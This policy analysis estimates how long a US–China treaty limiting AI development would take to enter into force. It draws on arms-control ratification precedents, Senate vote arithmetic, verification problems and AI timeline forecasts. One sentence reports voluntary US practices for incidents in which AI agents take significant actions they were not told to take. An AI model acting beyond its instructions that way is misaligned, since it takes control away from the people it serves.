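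The Trump administration opposes limits on AI development. The Associated Press reported in September that Trump had vowed never to "stifle" AI, and the accord he signed with six technology companies that month is voluntary. In October, American security and standards agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents take significant actions they were not told to take, according to *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), a digest by the Turkish law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin.

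The administration has nevertheless been willing to restrict who can use advanced AI. In June it cut off all foreign countries from the most powerful models of the American developer Anthropic for two weeks, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders to discuss AI at summit next week* (2026). This showed that Washington could act against a leading developer within days. But the restriction protected an American advantage, and a treaty would require the United States to give some of that advantage up.

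European politicians are more receptive to international rules. The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* reports that the European Parliament voted 405 to 133 for a resolution that, among other things, called for an international agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation. The resolution isn't binding, and the EU also has reasons to want more AI development of its own. EU leaders planned to discuss both international cooperation on AI governance and "AI sovereignty" at a summit in Dublin on 13 November, partly because the June cut-off had left them alarmed about depending on American technology.

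Finke notes that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind favoured slower development but worried that an international agreement might not be feasible. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their proposed agreement did not exist when they wrote, but think it could appear if leaders came to understand the risks as they do.

### Sixty-seven votes

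The clearest sign of interest in the Senate is a letter from 17 senators seeking a formal agreement. The letter doesn't commit them to vote for a treaty, and even if all 17 did, the treaty would need 50 more votes with every senator present. Thirty-four votes against would block it, and the other 83 senators may not have made up their minds.

Neither party will have two-thirds of the Senate that meets in January 2027, so a treaty would need votes from both. How many depends on the balance of seats:

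| Seats held by the president's party | Votes needed from the other party, if every senator in the president's party votes yes |
|---|---|
| 53 | 14 |
| 50 | 17 |
| 47 | 20 |

Republicans won 53 Senate seats in the 2024 elections. New START passed with 13 Republican votes and three senators absent, so the first row describes a slightly harder task than Obama's. In practice, some of the president's own party would also vote no, and each of those votes would have to be replaced by one from the other party.

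Trump is due to remain president until January 2029, and he would have to change his mind before signing a treaty. If he signed one, he might have the same advantage in the Senate that earlier Republican presidents had with arms control. If a later president signed one, a different Senate would consider it, so the 2027 numbers would be only a starting point.

Several clauses in Scher and colleagues' draft would be hard to get through any Senate. China's inspectors could stop an American company's training run by withholding approval. As a last resort, any party could take "Protective Actions", including sabotage and military strikes, against a country, member or not, that was developing superintelligence in breach of the agreement. The parties would agree not to treat such actions as provocations. Senators would be asked to accept in advance that China might lawfully attack an American data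 centre, although the clause would also allow American strikes on Chinese ones.

The draft's amendment process would cause a different dispute. The Executive Council could change the agreement by consensus, so an American president and the Chinese government could rewrite it without returning to the Senate. This would avoid the problem that START II's protocol faced, which needed a new Senate vote and never received one. But it would also give the president the kind of freedom that senators tried to remove with their condition on interpreting the INF Treaty. A compromise might let a technical body adjust thresholds within limits the Senate had already approved and send larger changes back for a vote.

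A president might try to avoid the two-thirds rule by calling the treaty something else. Lawyers could argue that the Arms Control and Disarmament Act does not cover commercial AI models. Even if they won that argument, the president would still need Congress to grant the legal authority to stop companies from training models.

### What inspectors would check and whom governments would restrain

Under most arms treaties, inspectors count objects that governments own. An AI treaty would have to control chips, computations and research, most of which belong to private companies. Scher and colleagues' draft makes the contrast concrete:

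| | Missile and warhead treaties | Scher and colleagues' draft |
|---|---|---|
| What the limit covers | Missiles, launchers, bombers and warheads | Training runs, chip clusters and research |
| What outsiders can see | Silos, submarines and large bases | Large data centres, but not what their chips are computing |
| Who must comply | Armed forces and weapons factories | AI companies, chip makers, cloud providers and researchers |
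| How quickly a party could cheat | Usually months or years to build weapons | About a day for a banned run on 10,000 H100s |

The last row follows from the draft's figures. A cluster of 10,000 H100s could reach the 10^24 limit in about 1.2 days, and one of 100,000 in under three hours. A country has 24 hours to admit inspectors after the Executive Council calls for a challenge inspection, so a banned run in a large data centre could be over before they arrived. The draft therefore calls for continuous monitoring of the chips, by inspectors or tamper-resistant equipment. INF inspectors could visit on a schedule because a missile would usually still exist a month later.

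A more basic weakness of the draft's challenge inspections is that the Executive Council must approve each one by consensus. Its only initial members are the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of itself. The parties could still use satellites and intelligence, and routine monitoring of declared sites would not need a new vote. But challenge inspections would fail when the two governments would most want them, which is when one suspects the other of hiding a site.

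Finding the largest data centres would be relatively easy. Facilities with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents are usually big, draw a great deal of electricity and give off heat that satellites can detect. Smaller clusters are harder to find, and Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. In their timetable, governments would begin monitoring the largest clusters on the first day and those above 1,000 chips by the tenth, but would not account for every covered cluster until the second year. The draft itself requires governments to locate and consolidate all covered clusters within 120 days of entry into force. Negotiators would have to reconcile the two, because otherwise honest governments would be in breach within months.

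Research would be even harder to check. Inspectors can't count ideas, so the draft relies on interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers, and it promises whistleblowers protection from retaliation and asylum abroad. Scher and colleagues think this could work because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier research. That may be true in 2026, but the number could grow as AI tools make researchers more productive. A research ban would also be unfamiliar to most civilian scientists.

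The draft would also need American legislation. Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 law that applied the CWC to American companies, and suggest that the government could take over private chips if it paid the owners, as the Constitution requires. Both houses of Congress would have to pass such a law and provide the money. If Congress passed it only after the president deposited the instrument of ratification, a delay like the CWC law's eighteen months would put it more than a year past the draft's 120-day deadline for registering chips.

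China's government would face less open resistance from companies, since it has more power over them, but outsiders would find its compliance harder to check. American journalists, employees and courts would probably expose a large violation by an American company sooner than anyone could expose one inside a Chinese military facility. The Soviet Union was also secretive, but it accepted the INF Treaty's inspections in 1987 because its leaders wanted the treaty.

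## Estimating when a signed AI treaty would bind

If the United States and China signed an AI treaty on 1 July 2027, the lags of six of the nine treaties would put its entry into force between November 2027 and October 2031. The other three give no date. A signing that early is unlikely, since the two countries only agreed to start a dialogue in September 2026, but the date makes the arithmetic easy to follow.

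The table also gives the same estimates for formal talks that open on 1 July 2027. The fast estimate uses New START's 349 days of negotiation, which would put signature on 14 June 2028. The middle estimate uses three years, roughly how long the NPT took and close to the median for the nine treaties, which would put signature in mid-2030.

| Lag taken from | Signed 1 July 2027 | Talks open 1 July 2027, fast | Talks open 1 July 2027, middling |
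|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I | 8 November 2027 | October 2028 | November 2030 |
| INF | 24 December 2027 | December 2028 | December 2030 |
| New START | 29 April 2028 | April 2029 | April 2031 |
| NPT | 4 March 2029 | February 2030 | March 2032 |
| START I | 5 November 2030 | October 2031 | November 2033 |
| CWC | 15 October 2031 | September 2032 | October 2034 |
| SALT II, START II, CTBT | No date | No date | No date |

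START I has the median lag of the nine treaties, so its row is the best single guess if treaties that never entered into force are included. The fast column is optimistic for an AI treaty, because New START replaced a treaty that both governments already knew well.

### How the dates compare with forecasts of advanced AI

Whether any of these dates is soon enough depends on what the treaty is meant to prevent. Scher and colleagues want governments to halt AI development before AI systems can automate AI research, because such systems might produce far more capable successors within months or a few years. Forecasters disagree about how soon AI will be able to automate AI research, partly because they are predicting different things.

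The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) forecasts when AI will reach a milestone called the Automated Coder, the point at which a company building advanced AI would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who leads the group, moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028. His co-forecaster Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026). The AI Futures Project later said its timelines had become slightly shorter again.

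In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI said it aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It said it had already built an "automated research intern", which does well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The 2028 date is a target rather than a forecast, and companies have reasons to announce ambitious targets, so it is better read as an early date than as the most likely one.

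In July 2026, the pooled predictions of users on the website Metaculus were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system". A weakly general system has to pass a set of tests, including a conversation test and an old Atari game. A general system also has to handle physical tasks such as assembling a model car.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much later dates for a more demanding milestone, AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming such AI arrives before 2100, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among people with strong forecasting records. The institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

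The next table counts how many of the nine treaties would have been in force by each date.

| Milestone | Date | Signed 1 July 2027 | Talks open then, fast | Talks open then, middling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's automated researcher (target) | March 2028 | 2 of 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Automated Coder, Kokotajlo | Mid-2028 | 3 of 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Weakly general AI, Metaculus | August 2028 | 3 of 9 | 0 | 0 |
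| Automated Coder, Lifland | Mid-2030 | 4 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 0 |
| First general AI system, Metaculus | October 2032 | 6 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Better than top professionals, Forecasting Research Institute | 2047 to 2050 | 6 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 6 of 9 |

If the Forecasting Research Institute's panel is right, even a treaty as slow as the Chemical Weapons Convention would take effect in time, and the main risk is that the treaty never takes effect at all. Under Kokotajlo's forecast, talks that opened in July 2027 would produce nothing binding before the Automated Coder arrived, even if they moved as fast as New START.

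Kokotajlo's date is a median, so he thinks the milestone is about as likely to come before mid-2028 as after it. If the shares of the nine treaties are treated as probabilities, this gives a rough upper limit on the chance that a treaty signed in July 2027 would take effect before the milestone. If the milestone comes before mid-2028, that chance is at most a third. If it comes later, the chance is at most two-thirds, because a third of the treaties never took effect. Averaging the two gives a limit of 50 percent. The same calculation with Lifland's date gives about 56 percent.

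The true chance would be lower than these ceilings, because the calculation assumes that the milestone arrives as late as possible within each half. It also assumes that AI progress has no effect on how quickly governments ratify. That is the weakest assumption, since alarming progress could make legislatures ratify faster or make a government less willing to give up its lead.

Governments could still use a treaty that took effect after one of these milestones to limit later AI development. But Scher and colleagues warn that a longer delay makes it more likely that chips will have spread, supply chains will have loosened and AI systems will be speeding up their own development, all of which would make monitoring harder.

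### Guest's forecast

In 2023, Oliver Guest, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, made the most detailed public attempt to forecast how long an AI treaty would take. He imagined an agreement including the United States and China that would ban training runs likely to produce powerful AI that humans could not control. Inspectors and monitoring features on the chips would check compliance, and members would restrict chip exports to non-members.

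His forecast starts from what he called a risk awareness moment, after which concern about extreme risks from AI is high enough that drastic measures become possible, though not inevitable. He estimated the time from that moment to signature by averaging the negotiating times in each of five groups of past agreements, then weighting the groups by how relevant he thought they were.

| Group of agreements | Weight | Mean time in years |
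|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet and US–Russian agreements on long-range nuclear weapons | 10% | 3.4 |
| First agreements on a category of nuclear weapons (SALT I, INF, NPT) | 20% | 3.9 |
| Nuclear safeguards agreements of richer countries | 20% | 9.4 |
| Multi-party agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 |
| Multi-party security agreements since 1945 proposed by a great power | 30% | 3.2 |

The weighted average is 4.5 years. The safeguards agreements that the NPT requires account for 1.9 of those years, although they have only a fifth of the weight. Guest also timed them differently, from the day a state joined the NPT until its safeguards agreement was in force, whereas the timing for the other four groups ends at signature. Without the safeguards agreements, and with the other weights kept in proportion, the average is 3.3 years.

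Guest then adjusted the average to about four years, with a 90 percent range of two to eight. He expected frightened governments to negotiate faster than the ones in his sample, and thought AI tools might help find compromises. But he also thought AI would be somewhat harder to verify than nuclear weapons, and noted that international agreements have become rarer since the Cold War. Governments might also deliberately move slowly to learn which safety measures work before committing to them.

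If the risk awareness moment came on 1 July 2027, Guest's forecast would put signature in mid-2031, with a range of mid-2029 to mid-2035. Mid-2031 is later than both dates in the table that count from the start of talks, although the middling one is within a year of it. The four-year estimate applies only if serious negotiations happen. Guest gave that a 40 percent chance, even assuming that leaders and the public in both countries were already alarmed and that campaigners were pushing hard for an agreement.

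He was much more optimistic about what would happen after signature. He gave a 70 percent chance that within six months of signature the agreement would be either fully in force or "informally mostly followed". Only two of the nine treaties (22 percent), SALT I and INF, were in force within six months.

"Mostly followed" is a weaker standard than "in force", so more of the treaties meet it. Washington and Moscow kept to most of SALT II's limits without ratifying it, and no state that signed the CTBT has carried out a confirmed nuclear test since the treaty opened for signature. Counting those two brings the total to four of nine. START I and the NPT are debatable. Both START I governments began retiring weapons early, and most of the NPT's signatories had no nuclear weapons to give up. If both count, the share rises to six of nine, or 67 percent, very close to Guest's figure.

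The 70 percent estimate is defensible, but most of it has to come from governments observing the treaty without being legally bound. Governments have done this mostly when the limits required them to give up little, as with SALT II. An AI treaty would probably require them to give up more, since stopping a training run that a company has already planned is an immediate loss.

Guest acknowledged that he could be wrong if governments would not trust each other without rigorous verification and that verification was complicated, because the delay after signature could then be substantial. Those conditions describe the United States and China fairly well. He also said that two more months of work might have moved his 70 percent estimate to anywhere between 40 and 80.

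### The Bristol follow-up

Guest left open whether four years would be quick enough. A follow-up from the Bristol AI Safety Centre tried to answer that and concluded that his agreement had at least a 40 percent chance of being in place in time to help.

The author put the chance that policymakers were already having a risk awareness moment at 44 percent in the United States and 57 percent in China, and the chance that one would happen by 2026 at 60 percent. It is doubtful that one has happened. American officials have become more worried about AI, but the Trump administration still opposes limits on its development.

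The author guessed that frightened governments could agree within one or two years, but the follow-up uses Guest's figure of four years because Guest had done more research. It then allows six months for the agreement to take effect and another six to twelve months for inspections and monitoring to work properly. If the schedule started at the end of 2026, it would finish between the end of 2031 and the middle of 2032.

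The deadline in the follow-up is less certain. It is the point at which economies would depend too heavily on AI for governments to restrict it, making the agreement pointless. The follow-up suggests that this might happen about two years before "transformative" AI, meaning AI that could raise world economic growth above 20 percent a year. It takes its date for transformative AI from a literature review with a median of 2045, which puts the deadline at about 2043. A schedule that ends in 2032 would finish well before then, but after the dates Kokotajlo (mid-2028) and Lifland (mid-2030) give for an Automated Coder, which is a lower bar than transformative AI.

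The 40 percent is a judgement rather than a product of the separate estimates. It rests partly on the follow-up's argument that verification bodies can start quickly, which cites the organisations set up under the CWC, the CTBT and the Treaty on Open Skies, which allowed observation flights over other countries. These examples are weaker evidence than they look. The CWC's inspectors started quickly only after the treaty had taken more than four years to enter into force. The CTBT's organisation has never been allowed to inspect anything, and the Open Skies treaty took almost ten years to enter into force.

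### What happened after Chernobyl

The nine treaties may be the wrong comparison for all these estimates, because if an AI system caused a disaster, governments might act much faster than they did over missiles. The best evidence for this is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which requires states to warn others promptly when an accident may spread radiation across a border.

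The reactor at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government took nearly three days to disclose it. On 21 May, the IAEA's board decided to have experts draft two agreements. According to the IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986), experts from 62 countries met in Vienna on 21 July and adopted both texts by 15 August. Governments approved them on 26 September. One of them, the notification convention, entered into force on 27 October, 31 days after it opened for signature and 184 days after the accident.

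Alarm clearly helped the experts finish in under four weeks, but so did having reporting guidelines to start from. The IAEA had published the guidelines in 1984, and the Soviet Union had helped write them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986).

Article 12 of the United Nations' *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) also made it easy for the convention to take effect quickly. It required only three states to consent, followed by a thirty-day wait, and it let a state consent by signature alone. Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway did so on the first day. The convention therefore took effect without the consent of any of the countries with the largest nuclear industries.

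Overheid.nl's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, shows when it bound each state. All of these signed on 26 September 1986:

| State | Bound from | Days after signing |
|---|---|---|
| Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway | 27 October 1986 | 31 |
| Soviet Union | 24 January 1987 | 120 |
| China | 11 October 1987 | 380 |
| United States | 20 October 1988 | 755 |
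| France | 6 April 1989 | 923 |
| Britain | 12 March 1990 | 1,263 |

The United States took two and a half times as long to become bound by the convention on reporting nuclear accidents as it later took with New START, which limited its nuclear forces. Fear of another Chernobyl led countries to draft and sign the convention within five months of the disaster, but it did not speed up ratification by the United States, France or Britain. One reason may be that ratifying sooner would have gained them little, since most countries with nuclear power plants had already said they would follow the convention voluntarily until it took effect.

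If an AI disaster happened on 1 July 2027 and a treaty followed at the same pace, the treaty would enter into force on 1 January 2028. It would not bind the United States until 25 December 2029.

The convention also required little of governments, which did not have to close a reactor or admit an inspector. The notification duty does not cover nuclear weapons, and a state may ask others to keep its information confidential. At the conference, delegates left proposals to cover weapons accidents and to require reports of smaller accidents for the IAEA's board to discuss later. Hans Blix, who headed the agency, called the result "the common denominator that was achievable today". When India ratified in 1988, it complained that the convention had "serious and inherent defects" because it left out military accidents.

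Treaties seem to take longer to enter into force when governments have to do more before joining. The 1986 convention on emergency assistance after a nuclear accident opened for signature on the same day as the convention on notification of accidents, and both needed only three states to join. But many countries had to pass legislation before they could join the assistance convention, and it took 153 days to enter into force, about five times as long as the notification convention.

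The Convention on Nuclear Safety, which requires states to apply safety rules to their own nuclear power plants, opened for signature in September 1994, more than eight years after Chernobyl. It needed 22 ratifications, including 17 from countries with reactors, and took effect 765 days after opening. The United States signed on the first day but was not bound until 10 July 1999, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2024). Adopting domestic safety standards is a much smaller concession for a government than giving up a military or commercial lead.

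The Limited Test Ban Treaty is a better precedent for an AI treaty prompted by a scare. It followed the Cuban missile crisis and took effect 66 days after signature, partly because it allowed underground tests. An AI treaty might take effect quickly for the same reason if, for example, it capped the size of training runs but left companies free to improve their algorithms. Governments would then have a treaty in force within months, but AI would keep getting more capable.

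A treaty that required a real sacrifice might still match the 1986 pace after a bad enough disaster, since no arms control treaty has followed a catastrophe on that scale. The precedents suggest that alarm speeds up drafting and signing more reliably than ratification. A government that wanted to use the alarm would therefore need to have the text ready beforehand, as the IAEA's guidelines were, and submit the treaty to its legislature before attention moved elsewhere.

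### Four ways to shorten the wait

Governments cannot choose how alarmed their legislatures will be, but they can choose how the treaty takes effect and what they prepare in advance. Four choices have some support in the record:

| Choice | Evidence that it saves time | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Require only a few ratifications | START I waited 761 days after Washington and Moscow had both approved it | Some countries with capable developers start outside |
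| Involve senators before signature | New START spent 223 days in the Senate before the vote | Senators can ask for concessions while the text is still open |
| Fix a date for ratification | INF's summit probably saved weeks, perhaps months | Whoever needs the date most has to pay for it |
| Prepare inspectors in advance | INF inspections began 30 days after entry into force | Money and early access, possibly for a treaty that never starts |

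Requiring few ratifications would probably save the most time, because fewer legislatures would have to approve the treaty before it took effect. The risk depends on how quickly countries outside the treaty could catch up. Scher and colleagues think the next closest country would probably reach the American and Chinese level in a couple of years. If so, a treaty could start with the United States and China alone, and the two governments would have about that long to bring in the others by offering benefits or threatening sanctions. Leaving out either of them would be riskier. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, less time than New START took to enter into force.

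It is harder to estimate how much time early Senate involvement would save, because the Senate can't consent to a text that doesn't exist. At best, senators who had settled their demands beforehand would approve the treaty as quickly as the ABM Treaty, which took 51 days. The INF Treaty took longer despite early consultation. Senators consulted early can also warn the treaty's opponents, and the Chinese government would learn from public hearings which American positions were weak.

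A fixed date works only if missing it hurts the people who would otherwise delay. The CWC's start date met that condition, but a date for exchanging instruments with China would not do so by itself, because the treaty could not begin without the United States and opponents would gladly let the date pass. The two presidents could tie the date to a summit that both wanted, or to the start of trade benefits that depended on ratification. As with INF, senators who knew that the president needed a vote by then could demand more in return for their support. A date can also be too early, as it was for the CTBT's supporters.

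Preparing inspectors shortens the period in which governments are bound by a treaty but cannot check each other, though it does not help bring the treaty into force. At INF's pace, a treaty signed on 1 July 2027 would allow inspections from 23 January 2028, and at New START's pace, from 28 June 2028. To be ready that quickly for an AI treaty, governments would have to test their inspection methods in working data centres. They would need to persuade companies to show trial inspectors their operations before the other country has promised anything binding.

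Combining all four choices would probably not cut the wait much below SALT I's 130 days. Even the Limited Test Ban Treaty took 66 days to enter into force, and at that pace a treaty signed on 1 July 2027 would bind on 5 September. These choices also help mainly with treaties that, unlike SALT II, already have enough votes for ratification.

Governments could also agree to observe the limits from the day of signature, through a mutual undertaking like the one that accompanied SALT I or through provisional application. There is some evidence that China would consider provisional application. According to the IAEA's list of declarations, China accepted it immediately when signing the nuclear accident notification convention in 1986, citing "the urgency of the question of nuclear safety". That committed China only to reporting accidents, whereas provisional limits on AI training would immediately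 affect companies in both countries.
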